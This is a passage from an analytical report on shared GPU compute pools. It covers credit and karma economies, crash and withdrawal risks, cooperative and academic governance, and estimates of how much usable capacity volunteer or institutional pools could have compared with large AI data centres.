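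AI Horde gives contributors credits called kudos, and users with more kudos go first in the queue. A volunteer's machine earns kudos for each job it completes, plus a small amount for every ten minutes it stays online. People without kudos can still use the service when there is spare capacity. The founder, who writes as db0, explained in *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde* that he expected far more users than servers and wanted to stop people from taking without giving. In another post, he predicted that when the service slowed, enough annoyed users would add their own GPUs to get priority.

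According to AI Horde's *Our Mission*, volunteers have produced more than 170 million images and 250 million texts since 2022. Most kudos, the credits that give users priority, go unspent, and most completed requests come from anonymous users. Generosity therefore seems to explain more of AI Horde's success than the prospect of priority does.

The service is also small. It produces hundreds of thousands of texts a day, but even 500,000 texts of 500 tokens each would be about 0.16% of the 160 billion tokens that Chutes, the paid network, handled on its busiest day.

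### Too few credits or too many

If members can save credits, they can lend compute at one time and borrow it at another, but the pool has to decide how many credits to issue. Kash and colleagues give the example of a baby-sitting cooperative in Washington, where parents paid each other in coupons worth half an hour each. When many couples saved their coupons and went out less, the others had few chances to earn any. The cooperative issued more coupons and activity recovered, but it then issued so many that most couples felt rich and nobody wanted to baby-sit.

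In Kash and colleagues' mathematical model, members offer to work only while their balance is below a certain level. Suppose 100 members each stop lending once they hold 50 credits. If the pool has issued 4,000 credits, at least 20 members are always willing to lend. If it has issued 5,000, all 100 can reach 50 and lending stops, which they call a monetary crash. They found that a credit system works best when the number of credits is just below the level that causes a crash, so a pool has to give up some efficiency to stay safely below it.

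Hoarders delay a crash by taking credits out of circulation, while altruists bring it closer by working even when nobody pays them. A pool with many altruists can keep running after a crash, but only on the compute they provide. AI Horde also risks inflation, because kudos never expire and free requests add to the supply by paying workers even when the user has no kudos. An expiry date would limit hoarding, but it would also penalise members who sensibly save for an emergency.

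Another design, called karma, keeps the total number of credits fixed and lets members bid them for resources. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), two drivers meet at a junction with 9 credits each. The driver in a hurry bids 6, the other bids 2, and the credits the winner spends go back to the users. In a compute pool, a member with a deadline could outbid one whose job can wait until the evening, which would reduce overuse at peak times.

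*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) points out that selling priority for money gives rich users a lasting advantage. A karma system avoids this because members earn credits by letting others go first. Few organisations have tried it, although food banks use a similar system to bid for donated food.

### Fees, minimum contributions and staff

Members can also pay for shared machines with money. Buchanan's *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?* recommends joining fees, annual dues or season tickets when charging for each use would cost too much. Inference software already counts tokens, so a pool could easily charge by use. A flat fee is simpler, but it gives members no reason to avoid busy times and can drive away light users. Suppose half the members use $20 of compute a month, the other half use $80, and everyone pays $50. The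 light users can save $30 by leaving and buying their compute elsewhere. The fee for the remaining members then has to rise to $80.

Requiring a minimum contribution prevents members from giving nothing, but they may still give something useless. Adar and Huberman recall that old bulletin boards made people upload files before downloading any, so users uploaded bad artwork or random text. A member of a GPU pool might similarly leave a slow card online only when demand is low. The pool can reduce this by counting only checked work and giving extra credit for busy hours.

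Reputation works best in groups small enough for members to notice who contributes. Two dozen universities would soon know which of them never lent its GPUs. In a pool of 50,000 strangers, members would have to rely on a published score, which invites the kind of cheating seen at SETI@home.

Paid staff can repair software, recruit members and chase those who fall behind, but members may be as reluctant to pay for staff as to lend GPUs. An engineer costing $150,000 a year would cost each member $1,500 in a pool of 100 and $15 in a pool of 10,000. The larger pool can afford staff more easily, but it also depends less on each member's contribution. Outside money can help, as it has for AI Horde, which has relied on donations and a grant from NLnet, a foundation that funds open internet projects.

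The right arrangement depends on when members need compute and whether they own any:

| Arrangement | Members with different peak times | Members without a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Unsuitable, since both must need something at once | Excludes them |
| Credits for lending | Very suitable | Suitable only if they can earn credits in other ways, such as writing documentation |
| Karma bidding | Very suitable | Suitable if someone else provides the machines |
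| Flat fee | Suitable, but doesn't encourage off-peak use | Very suitable |
| Minimum contribution | Suitable if members can choose their hours | Suitable only if they can pay instead |
| Reputation | Suitable in small groups | Suitable if other kinds of help count |
| Staff running shared machines | Very suitable | Suitable if they can afford the dues |

### When every member needs the pool at once

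None of these arrangements adds capacity in a crisis. Suppose 100 members own one GPU each, and each needs compute a tenth of the time. On average ten are active, so each can use ten GPUs. If their needs are unrelated, the chance that more than 20 want compute at once is less than one in a thousand. In general,

GPUs per active member = 1 ÷ share of members who need compute

If an emergency makes 80 members need compute at the same time, each gets only 1.25 GPUs. If all 100 need it, each gets one, the same as before joining.

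A pool meant as a counterweight to a concentrated owner is especially vulnerable to members withdrawing their chips at the same time. If the concentrated owner launched a large cyberattack, for example, every member would want to search its own systems for flaws that day. A large owner can move its chips to the most urgent job, whereas each member of a pool has a reason to take its own back. WWW.Serve, the credit-based market that Wang and colleagues designed, lets providers leave at any time because they usually put their own work first. This makes joining attractive but doesn't protect against a rush to leave. Kash and colleagues assume that members' ability to help is independent, or nearly so, which would not hold in an emergency.

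Saved credits would make the shortage more obvious. If 1,000 members had each saved 500 GPU-hours and all tried to use them at once, the pool's 1,000 GPUs would need three weeks to supply the hours. AI Horde tells workers that they can always get back as much effort as they put in, but no pool could keep that promise if everyone asked on the same day.

The NTP Pool, a volunteer network that provides the time to computers, went through such a collapse. *On Borrowed Time* (2026) explains that the pool runs no time servers of its own and directs requests to volunteers, mostly by location. In November 2024, the Russian zone lost about 95% of its active servers, according to a participant in the operators' discussion *Collapse of Russia country zone*. One volunteer had asked for very little traffic but received 250 to 300 megabits per second, which overwhelmed his router. He withdrew because the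 gate to his yard depended on the same internet connection.

Each withdrawal increased the load on the remaining servers. If 100 servers are running at 80% of capacity and 20 leave, the other 80 are running at full capacity, and any further departure overloads them. Some participants blamed the pool's monitoring system for wrongly marking servers as offline. Others replied that the number of registered servers had also fallen, so operators must have been removing them deliberately.

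The zone recovered after an appeal for help, and soon had nearly twice as many servers as before. The extra traffic had apparently come from a fault in smart speakers made by Yandex, a Russian technology company. People will therefore help in a crisis, but these volunteers did not urgently need their servers for something else, and some had rented machines they were unlikely to keep paying for.

A pool could ask members for a deposit, but it would have to be very large. If an hour on a member's own GPU is worth $20 to that member in an emergency and the pool credits $1, keeping the GPU in the pool for 100 hours would take a deposit of more than $1,900, which is almost the price of an RTX 5090.

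It would be cheaper to recruit members who are unlikely to face the same emergency, and to fill the pool on ordinary days with work that can wait. If two-thirds of the pool's capacity usually goes to overnight jobs such as reading leases, pausing them would triple the capacity available for urgent work, provided members kept their machines online.

The pool could also own or lease some machines itself, since no member could take those back. At $33 an hour, a reserve server with eight H100s would cost about $290,000 a year, or $2,900 for each of 100 members. Members would have to pay even in years when nothing went wrong, and each would again be tempted to let the others pay.

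## Who decides what a shared pool is used for?

A pool with a reserve server needs rules about who may use that server and for what. Any pool also has to choose which models to run, decide whose jobs go first, ban some uses and pay for new hardware. Several groups that share inference already make these decisions, some by vote and others through staff.

### A cooperative that buys its compute

Nathan Schneider, who studies cooperatives at the University of Colorado Boulder, founded the Inference Cooperative in September 2026. Its first charter gave him all the power but had to change once the group reached 50 members, which it did in about a month (Schneider, 2026, *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*). Under the new charter, members can adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager.

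Members pay at least $5 a month, and many pay $15. Everyone gets one vote and $15 of credit for using the models, and can buy more credit. If half the members paid $5 and half paid $15, the cooperative would take in an average of $10 each. It would then lose money once members used more than two-thirds of their $15 credit, assuming a dollar of credit costs it a dollar. The cooperative expects to change its prices as use grows and will let members decide how.

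The cooperative runs open-weight models through European inference providers and seems to own no AI chips so far. Schneider chose inference because its cost rises with use, so a group can start with little capital. The providers replace old chips and recover the cost through their prices. Even renting one server with eight H100s full-time would take the dues of about 1,600 members paying $15 a month.

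Buying as a group can get members better prices and privacy terms, but it leaves the chips with large owners. If compute becomes scarce, the cooperative has to compete for it like any other customer. A cooperative that owns chips can keep running them for its members whatever the rental price, as long as it can afford replacements. Inference Cooperative's members may want to move toward ownership. *Compute Working Group*, a scope document they approved on 25 November 2026, lists maintaining cooperative-owned compute among the group's tasks.

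A cooperative can also borrow capacity. In *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI, a consumer cooperative that offers Switzerland's publicly developed models, asks other organisations to supply the compute for a pilot.

### One service from several clusters

OpenTela is free software that combines separately managed academic computers into one inference service. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenTela* that Swiss researchers have used it for more than 22 months.

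Academic clusters usually lend machines for a fixed time, such as 12 hours. A researcher who borrows machines starts a model on them through OpenTela, which adds them to a shared list. Every machine keeps a copy of this list. Users send all requests to one address and may name the providers they trust. Software at that address finds the trusted machines running the requested model and, by default, picks one at random. OpenTela needs no administrator rights, so each cluster can keep its existing rules.

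The service has handled 15 billion tokens for more than 1,000 researchers. That is less than a tenth of what Chutes handled on its busiest day. Researchers used 142 models, 96 of which they had trained themselves, but two popular models accounted for more than four-fifths of the tokens.

The OpenTela deployment is less dispersed than the design allows. Its three clusters are managed separately, but all belong to Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The deployment shows that one service can work across different management systems. It doesn't show that independent owners can agree on how to run it. Control is also less dispersed than the machines, because only software signed by OpenTela's maintainers can join and whoever runs the public address can shut out a user.

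### Shared university machines and members' own computers

Empire AI is a non-profit consortium with its own machines at the University at Buffalo. New York State announced it in January 2024 with $400 million in funding, $275 million of it public. The founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. Members get access to more compute than most could buy alone, but replacing the chips will probably depend on future state budgets.

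Other academic services leave many decisions to staff. CSCS grants access to its inference service by project, through calls for proposals, partnerships or the cscs2go programme. According to Vector Institute's *Inference Platform*, everyone in the Canadian institute's community can use its service, but engineers add the models and users can only make requests. EGI's *FedLLM*, a service from a European federation of research computing centres, admits researchers through groups called virtual organisations.

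In co/core, members pool computers they already own. Silicon Florist's *another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of cocore* (2026) explains that members trade compute for credits, each worth about one token of model output. It also borrows the idea of patronage dividends, which cooperatives pay members based on how much each one uses the service. Job records stay on the user's own part of the network, so a rival exchange could read them and offer different terms. Unhappy members could move without losing their history, but each departure would leave the original pool with fewer chips.

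The software company Graze, which built co/core, calls it an experiment, warns against using it for confidential work, and says only one exchange is running.

### Which models run and whose jobs go first

In the Swiss service, whoever borrows the machines usually chooses the model. The community also picks a few models to keep running permanently, including Apertus, which Swiss researchers developed. Providers must say in a model's name if they have compressed it. Yao and colleagues adopted this rule because users otherwise couldn't tell what they were getting.

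Dividing GPUs by a rule that seems fair can reduce the number of requests they handle. Yao and colleagues tested a rule that divided 56 GPUs among three models according to each model's size and how often people requested it. The largest model received all 32 of the newest chips, the middle one ran short, and the cluster handled fewer requests overall than under a rule designed to minimise average waiting time. But minimising the average can also be unfair, since a few users with unusual models may have to wait a long time.

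Demand also comes in bursts. One model's busiest minute had 88 times as many tokens as its average active minute, so fixed shares would leave some users waiting while other machines sat idle. Even so, OpenTela doesn't take machines away from little-used models, because users want predictable service. A pool that lends machines for short periods can limit this waste without interrupting anyone.

### Forbidden uses and legal responsibility

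A pool can't enforce a ban on fraud or cyberattacks unless someone can detect them. Yao and colleagues collected usage data that includes times, models and token counts but not prompts, and users whose data rules forbid tracking can avoid it. The Inference Cooperative offers some models in encrypted enclaves, where its own staff can't read prompts. With these protections, a pool has to rely on complaints or suspicious patterns of use to detect abuse.

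OpenTela lets users choose which providers to trust, but Yao and colleagues don't describe a way for providers to choose users. A pool could add one by accepting jobs only from named institutions, each responsible for disciplining its own users. That would work for universities but would exclude people who don't belong to one.

The people who vote on how a pool is used may not be legally responsible for it. The Inference Cooperative's legal sponsor is Metagov, a non-profit that Schneider co-leads. Someone with a claim against the cooperative would probably pursue Metagov, so Metagov has good reason to block a risky use even if members approve it. If members dismissed Schneider as manager, he would still co-lead the organisation legally responsible for the project.

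Members face more risk if a pool has no legal entity. After a $55 million theft from bZx, a crypto-lending project, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit over the theft proceed in 2023 on the theory that holders of the project's voting tokens were partners who shared liability. Collab.Land's *Co-op Charter* (2023) instead organizes its token holders as a limited cooperative association under Colorado law, which generally protects members from the group's debts.

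### Ostrom's principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The table applies them to the groups above.

| Principle | Where a group meets it | Where it is weak or missing |
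|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | The Inference Cooperative has paying members, and the Swiss service requires an institutional login | OpenTela checks the software a provider runs, but not whether the provider is trustworthy |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in line with costs | OpenTela works within each cluster's rules | The Inference Cooperative gives the same credit for $5 as for $20 |
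| Users help make the rules | The Inference Cooperative's members can adopt binding policies | At the Vector Institute, users can only request models |
| Monitoring | OpenTela tracks use and checks that machines are working | It can't detect a provider who secretly records prompts |
| Penalties that increase with repeated or serious offences | OpenTela gives a failing machine time to recover before removing it | Yao and colleagues describe no similar steps for people who misuse the service |
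| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The Inference Cooperative has a public forum | Yao and colleagues describe no procedure for disputes between users and providers |
| Authorities respect the group's right to organise | The Inference Cooperative has a legal sponsor | The sponsor may overrule members to protect itself |
| Layers of organisation for larger systems | OpenTela leaves daily management to each cluster | All three Swiss clusters belong to one centre |

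The missing penalties matter most in deciding who may suspend a member. A pool that can only tolerate or expel a member will hesitate to act against one that provides a lot of GPUs. It could instead start with a warning, then reduce the member's priority, and suspend the member only if the problem continued. Someone other than the complainant should hear any appeal.

Ostrom's evidence applies only partly to compute pools. The groups in her book had between 50 and 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource for their income. A pool member can buy tokens elsewhere more easily than a farmer can find another river, and so has less reason to spend time negotiating rules. GPU time is easier to manage than fish in one respect, because heavy use today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply.

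### One vote each, or votes by contribution

Suppose a university owns 600 of a pool's 1,000 GPUs and 20 smaller members own 20 each. The voting rule determines how many allies the university needs:

| Voting rule | University's share of votes | Allies needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 5% | 10 |
| Votes equal to the square root of GPUs | 21% | 8 |
| One vote per GPU | 60% | None |

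With one vote per member, 11 small members owning 22% of the GPUs could decide how everyone's machines are used, and the university might leave, taking most of the pool's capacity with it. With one vote per GPU, the university would win every vote. Bittensor weights votes by stake, which has concentrated power in much the same way.

Groups outside inference use versions of both. Some Collab.Land members vote according to how many crypto tokens they hold. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, lets each company in its Premier tier appoint a board member.

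The square-root rule is a compromise, but it works only if members can't register under several names. If the university split itself into 30 members with 20 GPUs each, it would have 60% of the votes under all three rules. A group of known institutions can prevent this fairly easily. A pool of anonymous volunteers would need to verify their identities, which may put them off.

Cooperatives usually give large contributors more of the proceeds instead of more votes. Schneider, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Towards Cooperative Ledger Governance Models*, describes this as one vote per member, with dividends in proportion to participation. In this pool, the university would have one vote on the rules but could claim 60% of the GPU time when the machines were full. It would have less reason to leave, especially if it could also refuse certain kinds of job on its own machines.

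### Acting quickly in a crisis

Software doesn't have to delay a pool's response. In tests with 8 to 128 machines, news of a change reached 95% of OpenTela's machines within a second.

People take longer to agree. On 18 November 2026, jbwexler asked the Inference Cooperative's members whether its chat program should have web search on by default, and noted that the change was technically simple (*Decide whether web search should be on by default*, 2026). The question was still open on 30 November, with 11 comments. The decision wasn't urgent, so members might well decide faster in an emergency. But any change to the cooperative's compute also needs their approval, and its compute group goes dormant if they can't agree on a proposal.

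Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes four AI agents that do limited jobs for the group and a person who keeps root access, or full control of the server. That person could presumably stop the service within minutes without a vote, even if the members objected.

Reassigning machines could take longer in a system like the Swiss one. If researchers had borrowed machines for 12 hours at random times, only half would become free in the first six hours unless the cluster's managers interrupted jobs. OpenTela also has no strong guarantees of availability.

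Members could agree on emergency powers beforehand. For example, an elected officer might pause overnight work and give the machines to one urgent job for 72 hours, with any extension needing members' approval. The officer would briefly hold the kind of concentrated power the pool was meant to counter, so the rules should limit which machines and jobs the power covers.

### Whether members are independent

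A pool can't act as a check on a powerful company or government that its members depend on. Universities may be less independent than they seem. Schneider reports that his own university signed a large ChatGPT contract with almost no consultation. Empire AI's universities would find it difficult to use their machines against the wishes of New York State, which provided more than two-thirds of the initial money.

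Companies can have even stronger conflicts of interest. The PyTorch Foundation's founding board came from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Four of those six are among the five largest owners of AI compute. That may suit a software foundation, but a compute pool with the same board could hardly oppose those four.

The Swiss service relies on public machines and money, so American AI companies have little direct control over it. But its clusters all depend on one national centre, and the Swiss government could stop all of them if it objected to a use. The Inference Cooperative is less tied to any one government, but it can still lose access if its providers close its accounts.

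A pool could recruit members in several countries and require them to disclose contracts with large AI companies. It could also bar members from voting on matters that affect a company they depend on. But if most universities had contracts with the same company, very few could vote on how to respond to it.

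## How large a pool would match a concentrated actor on a given job?

A pool loses capacity at every step between the chips people own and the answers it can use. Most owners never join, and members' machines are often off or busy. When the machines do work, they produce fewer tokens than data-centre chips with the same rating, and they spend part of their time on checks. Together these losses give

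usable capacity = raw capacity × share that joins × share of time available × relative efficiency ÷ copies run

- Raw capacity is the combined rating, in H100e, of all the chips whose owners could join.
- The share that joins counts chips, not people, since some members own many.
- The share of time available covers the hours when a member's machine is on, online and free for the pool's work.
- Relative efficiency is the ratio estimated earlier for pooled and data-centre chips.
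- Copies run is the total computing per accepted answer. It equals 1 with no checks and 2 if the pool does every job twice.

Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, used a similar formula for the 331,785 computers running SETI@home in February 2006. In theory, these machines could do about 535 trillion calculations per second. Idle time, other programs, double-checking and competing projects reduced that to 28%, or about 150 trillion. But the paper reports a sustained rate of only 95.5 trillion, so even a formula that includes measured losses can overestimate capacity.

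### How many owners join

In 2006, about a million of the world's billion PCs, or 0.1%, took part in volunteer computing. Anderson and Fedak expected that share to grow tenfold or a hundredfold, but it shrank. In 2018, Anderson, who created BOINC, counted 700,000 active devices against more than two billion PCs, or at most 0.035%. His later memoir, *A brief history of BOINC* (2022), puts the number of computers at 60,000 and falling, though he says he kept no records.

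Polls suggest that far more people would help than do now. *Volunteer Computing in the Next Decade* (Anderson, 2012) reports that about 5% of people said they would pay $5 a month to help with research such as curing cancer, a share Anderson equated to 75 million PCs. His 2018 paper cites studies in which 5% to 10% of people who learned about volunteer computing took part. From those rates he estimated that volunteers could supply hundreds of exaFLOPS, while the real network averaged 0.093 exaFLOPS.

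Much of that gap exists because few people hear of such projects. If 5% to 10% of those who hear about a pool join it, the organisers must reach 20% to 40% of all owners to recruit 2% of them. Anderson writes that "volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs." SETI@home had about a year of worldwide press coverage and passed a million volunteers, but later projects got little attention. Hot computers, noisy fans, electricity bills and security worries also put people off. SETI@home dropped from about 600,000 volunteers to 300,000 when it moved them to new software.

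The pool would also have to keep recruiting. The average SETI@home computer stayed for 91 days, although that figure is too low because it excludes machines that were still active. If cards stayed that long, keeping 200,000 in a pool would take about 2,200 new ones a day, or 800,000 a year.

The best result came from Folding@home during the pandemic. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) counted about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak. They estimated a total speed of 1.01 exaFLOPS by including every device that took part within a three-day window and assuming a conservative speed for each. The project's website reported 2.43 exaFLOPS, probably in part because it used a longer window.

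### How much of the time members' machines are free

In 2006, SETI@home's program was running 81% of the time on the average volunteer's computer, and the owner's settings let it work for 84% of that. Other software took about a tenth of the processor time in that period, which left SETI@home with 61% of the total. Anderson's 2018 estimate is similar for desktops, at 60%, but lower for phones, at 40%.

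A pool of gaming cards would probably get less computing time than the 2006 figures suggest. Those figures cover only computers that had finished work in the previous two weeks, so their owners were fairly committed volunteers. About 72% of them let the program run while they used the computer, but few gamers would let a language model fill their card's memory during a game, and Anderson notes that GPU jobs can make a film stutter. Availability would also vary over the day in a way the average doesn't show, because many cards would be busy with games on the same evenings.

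### From ten million cards to 1,800 H100e

Suppose there are 10 million gaming cards rated at 0.1 H100e each, so the raw capacity is a million H100e. These inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for volunteers running a small model:

1. If 2% of the cards join, the pool has 20,000 H100e.
2. If they are available 40% of the time, it averages 8,000.
3. At 25% of a data centre's efficiency, that does the work of 2,000.
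4. With 1.1 copies of each job, about 1,800 remain.

This pool's 200,000 cards are fewer than Folding@home had at its peak, so the example is ambitious but has a precedent. The 25% efficiency is slightly below the range estimated earlier for a small model that fits on each card.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, had about 300,000 H100e. Each card in the pool contributes about 0.009 usable H100e, so matching such a site would take 33 million cards. The example has only 10 million, and if all their owners joined, the pool would have 91,000 H100e. The 300,000 figure may also be too low, since Epoch AI later estimated that the Indiana campus Anthropic uses had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

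The table adds a low and a high case for the same 10 million cards. In the low case, volunteers join at the 2006 rate, run a large model split across homes and do every job twice. The last column covers a pool of universities, governments and independent clouds with data-centre chips. Its raw capacity, roughly 3.3 million H100e, is the earlier estimate for smaller owners.

| Input | Low | Starting case | High | Institutions |
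|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity (H100e) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3.3 million |
| Share that joins | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of time available | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Relative efficiency | 2% | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Copies run | 2 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Usable capacity (H100e) | 4 | 1,800 | 35,000 | 32,000 |

The institutions join at half the high case's rate but have almost as much usable capacity, and they can run much larger models. They would match a 300,000-H100e site if 46% of their chips joined, or if 23% joined and were available to the pool full time.

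Institutions have pooled machines on a large scale before. In 2020 the US Department of Energy set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which combined 16 supercomputers with more than 36,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral*. *COVID-19 Diagnostics, Tools, and Prevention* lists national laboratories, NASA and universities among the consortium's members, but also Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. A pool meant to counter the largest owners could not rely on Google or Amazon to contribute machines.

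### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input of the starting case at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Range | Usable capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share that joins | 0.1% to 10% | 91 to 9,100 |
| Relative efficiency | 2% to 60% | 145 to 4,400 |
| Rating of each card | 0.06 to 0.42 H100e | 1,100 to 7,600 |
| Share of time available | 30% to 70% | 1,400 to 3,200 |
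| Copies run | 2 to 1.02 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Recruitment has the largest effect on the pool's capacity, followed by efficiency. Organisers control efficiency mainly through their choice of job and model, because it falls sharply when a model is too large for one machine. Better checking methods can at most double capacity here, and matter more for whether anyone can trust the answers.

The formula wrongly treats the inputs as independent. BOINC's volunteers mostly have modern, high-end computers, so the first 2% of owners to join would probably bring better cards than average. The next 8% might bring weaker ones and switch them off more often. Raising participation from 2% to 10% would then multiply capacity by less than five.

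### Three jobs with the same model

How far a pool falls short also depends on the job. If the model has to be split across eight home computers, as in the earlier example of a chain with 30-millisecond links, the starting case's 25% efficiency no longer applies. At 2% efficiency, roughly what a real test over home-speed connections achieved, the same 200,000 cards provide only about 145 usable H100e.

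DeepSeek's figures for its own service give a rough idea of the capacity each job needs. Each GPU processed about 2,800 tokens per second, excluding cached input, and 1,070 of those were output tokens.

| Job | Data centre (300,000 H100e) | Institutions (32,000) | Home pool (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a million files | 5 seconds | 45 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Serve 100,000 live users | Under 1% of its chips, at 20 tokens per second each | About 6% of its capacity, at the same speed | 62,000 users, at 2.5 tokens per second each |
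| Write one 10,000-token chain of reasoning | 100 seconds | 100 seconds, on one fast server | 49 minutes |

If the model reads 3,000 tokens per file and writes 1,000, the scan takes about 400 H100e-hours. Doubling the home pool would cut its time from 2.8 hours to 1.4, because each file is a separate work unit. The last few files can still delay the whole job if they go to slow machines, which Anderson calls the straggler effect. He proposes giving those files to fast, reliable computers, and perhaps giving each file to more than one.

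The difference in size matters far more for a more thorough scan. If the model used a million tokens on each file, the job would take the data centre 20 minutes, the institutions three hours and the home pool four weeks. Someone defending a network against an attacker with the data centre could not wait four weeks. To finish in a day, the home pool would need 5.7 million cards.

With about 60% more cards, the home pool could serve all 100,000 live users, but each would still get 2.5 tokens per second, roughly half as fast as people read. Adding more members wouldn't fix this, because even a user with a whole chain of computers to themselves would get only 3.4 tokens per second.

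More nodes cannot speed up the single chain of reasoning. At 3.4 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take 49 minutes, compared with 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. If each of the eight gaming PCs drops out every ten hours on average, there is a 48% chance that at least one leaves before the chain is finished.

The pool can match a concentrated owner on this job if one member, such as a university, has a server that can hold the whole model and run it at 100 tokens per second. That one server would help more than any number of gamers' machines.

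### How much of its fleet the owner would use

A concentrated actor also uses its chips for other work, so its total compute is an upper limit on what it would use for one job. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other uses such as recommending content. Outside estimates for mid-2025 attributed about half of Meta's compute to recommendation systems.

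If an owner assigned 400 chips to the simpler scan of a million files, the job would take an hour, and the home pool would take less than three times as long. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100e. The institutions could match that, but the starting case's 1,800 H100e is only about 0.1% of OpenAI's total.

Moving all its compute to one job would be expensive for an owner, because it would interrupt service to paying customers and training runs. The owner might still do so in an emergency, and a pool meant to keep the owner in check should plan for that.

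### A standing pool or one built in a crisis

Folding@home grew very fast once the pandemic began. More than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to its *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. Zimmerman and colleagues report growth from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. But the project was already 20 years old and had working software, scientists with jobs ready to send out, and a core of regular volunteers.

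The project still could not use all its volunteers at first. About two weeks in, its director, Gregory Bowman, noticed a strain on the system and thought it was a bug (Wondwossen, *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*). The project ran out of simulations to hand out, and incoming data overloaded its servers, Inter Press Service reported. An emergency grant from the National Science Foundation helped pay for new servers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies that helped the project expand its systems. All three are among the five largest owners of AI compute, so a pool trying to counter one of them might not get the same help.

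An AI pool would also have to distribute the model to its members. A server with a 10-gigabit connection would need about 15 days to send an 8-gigabyte file to 200,000 members, unless they passed copies to one another. If members stored the model in advance, they could start within minutes.

A small pool is fairly cheap for its organisers to keep ready. Anderson put the cost of a typical BOINC project at about $100,000 a year, which covers a few servers and a part-time administrator, while volunteers pay for their own computers and electricity. Running ordinary jobs in quiet times would also reveal faults before an emergency. The organisers could then prepare spare servers and a queue of jobs for a sudden rush of members.

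### Keeping up as the target grows

If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling each year, participation in the starting case would have to rise from 2% to 8% after one year and 32% after two to keep the same ratio with the same kind of cards. It would pass 100% in the third year. Better cards would delay that point, but home users would have to replace their cards far more often than most do now.

Institutions can buy newer chips, but they have to compete for them with the largest laboratories. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80%. Everyone else's share would fall to about 20%, though they would still have much more compute than today. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because AI companies' capital spending is already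 approaching $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would give pools more time to catch up.
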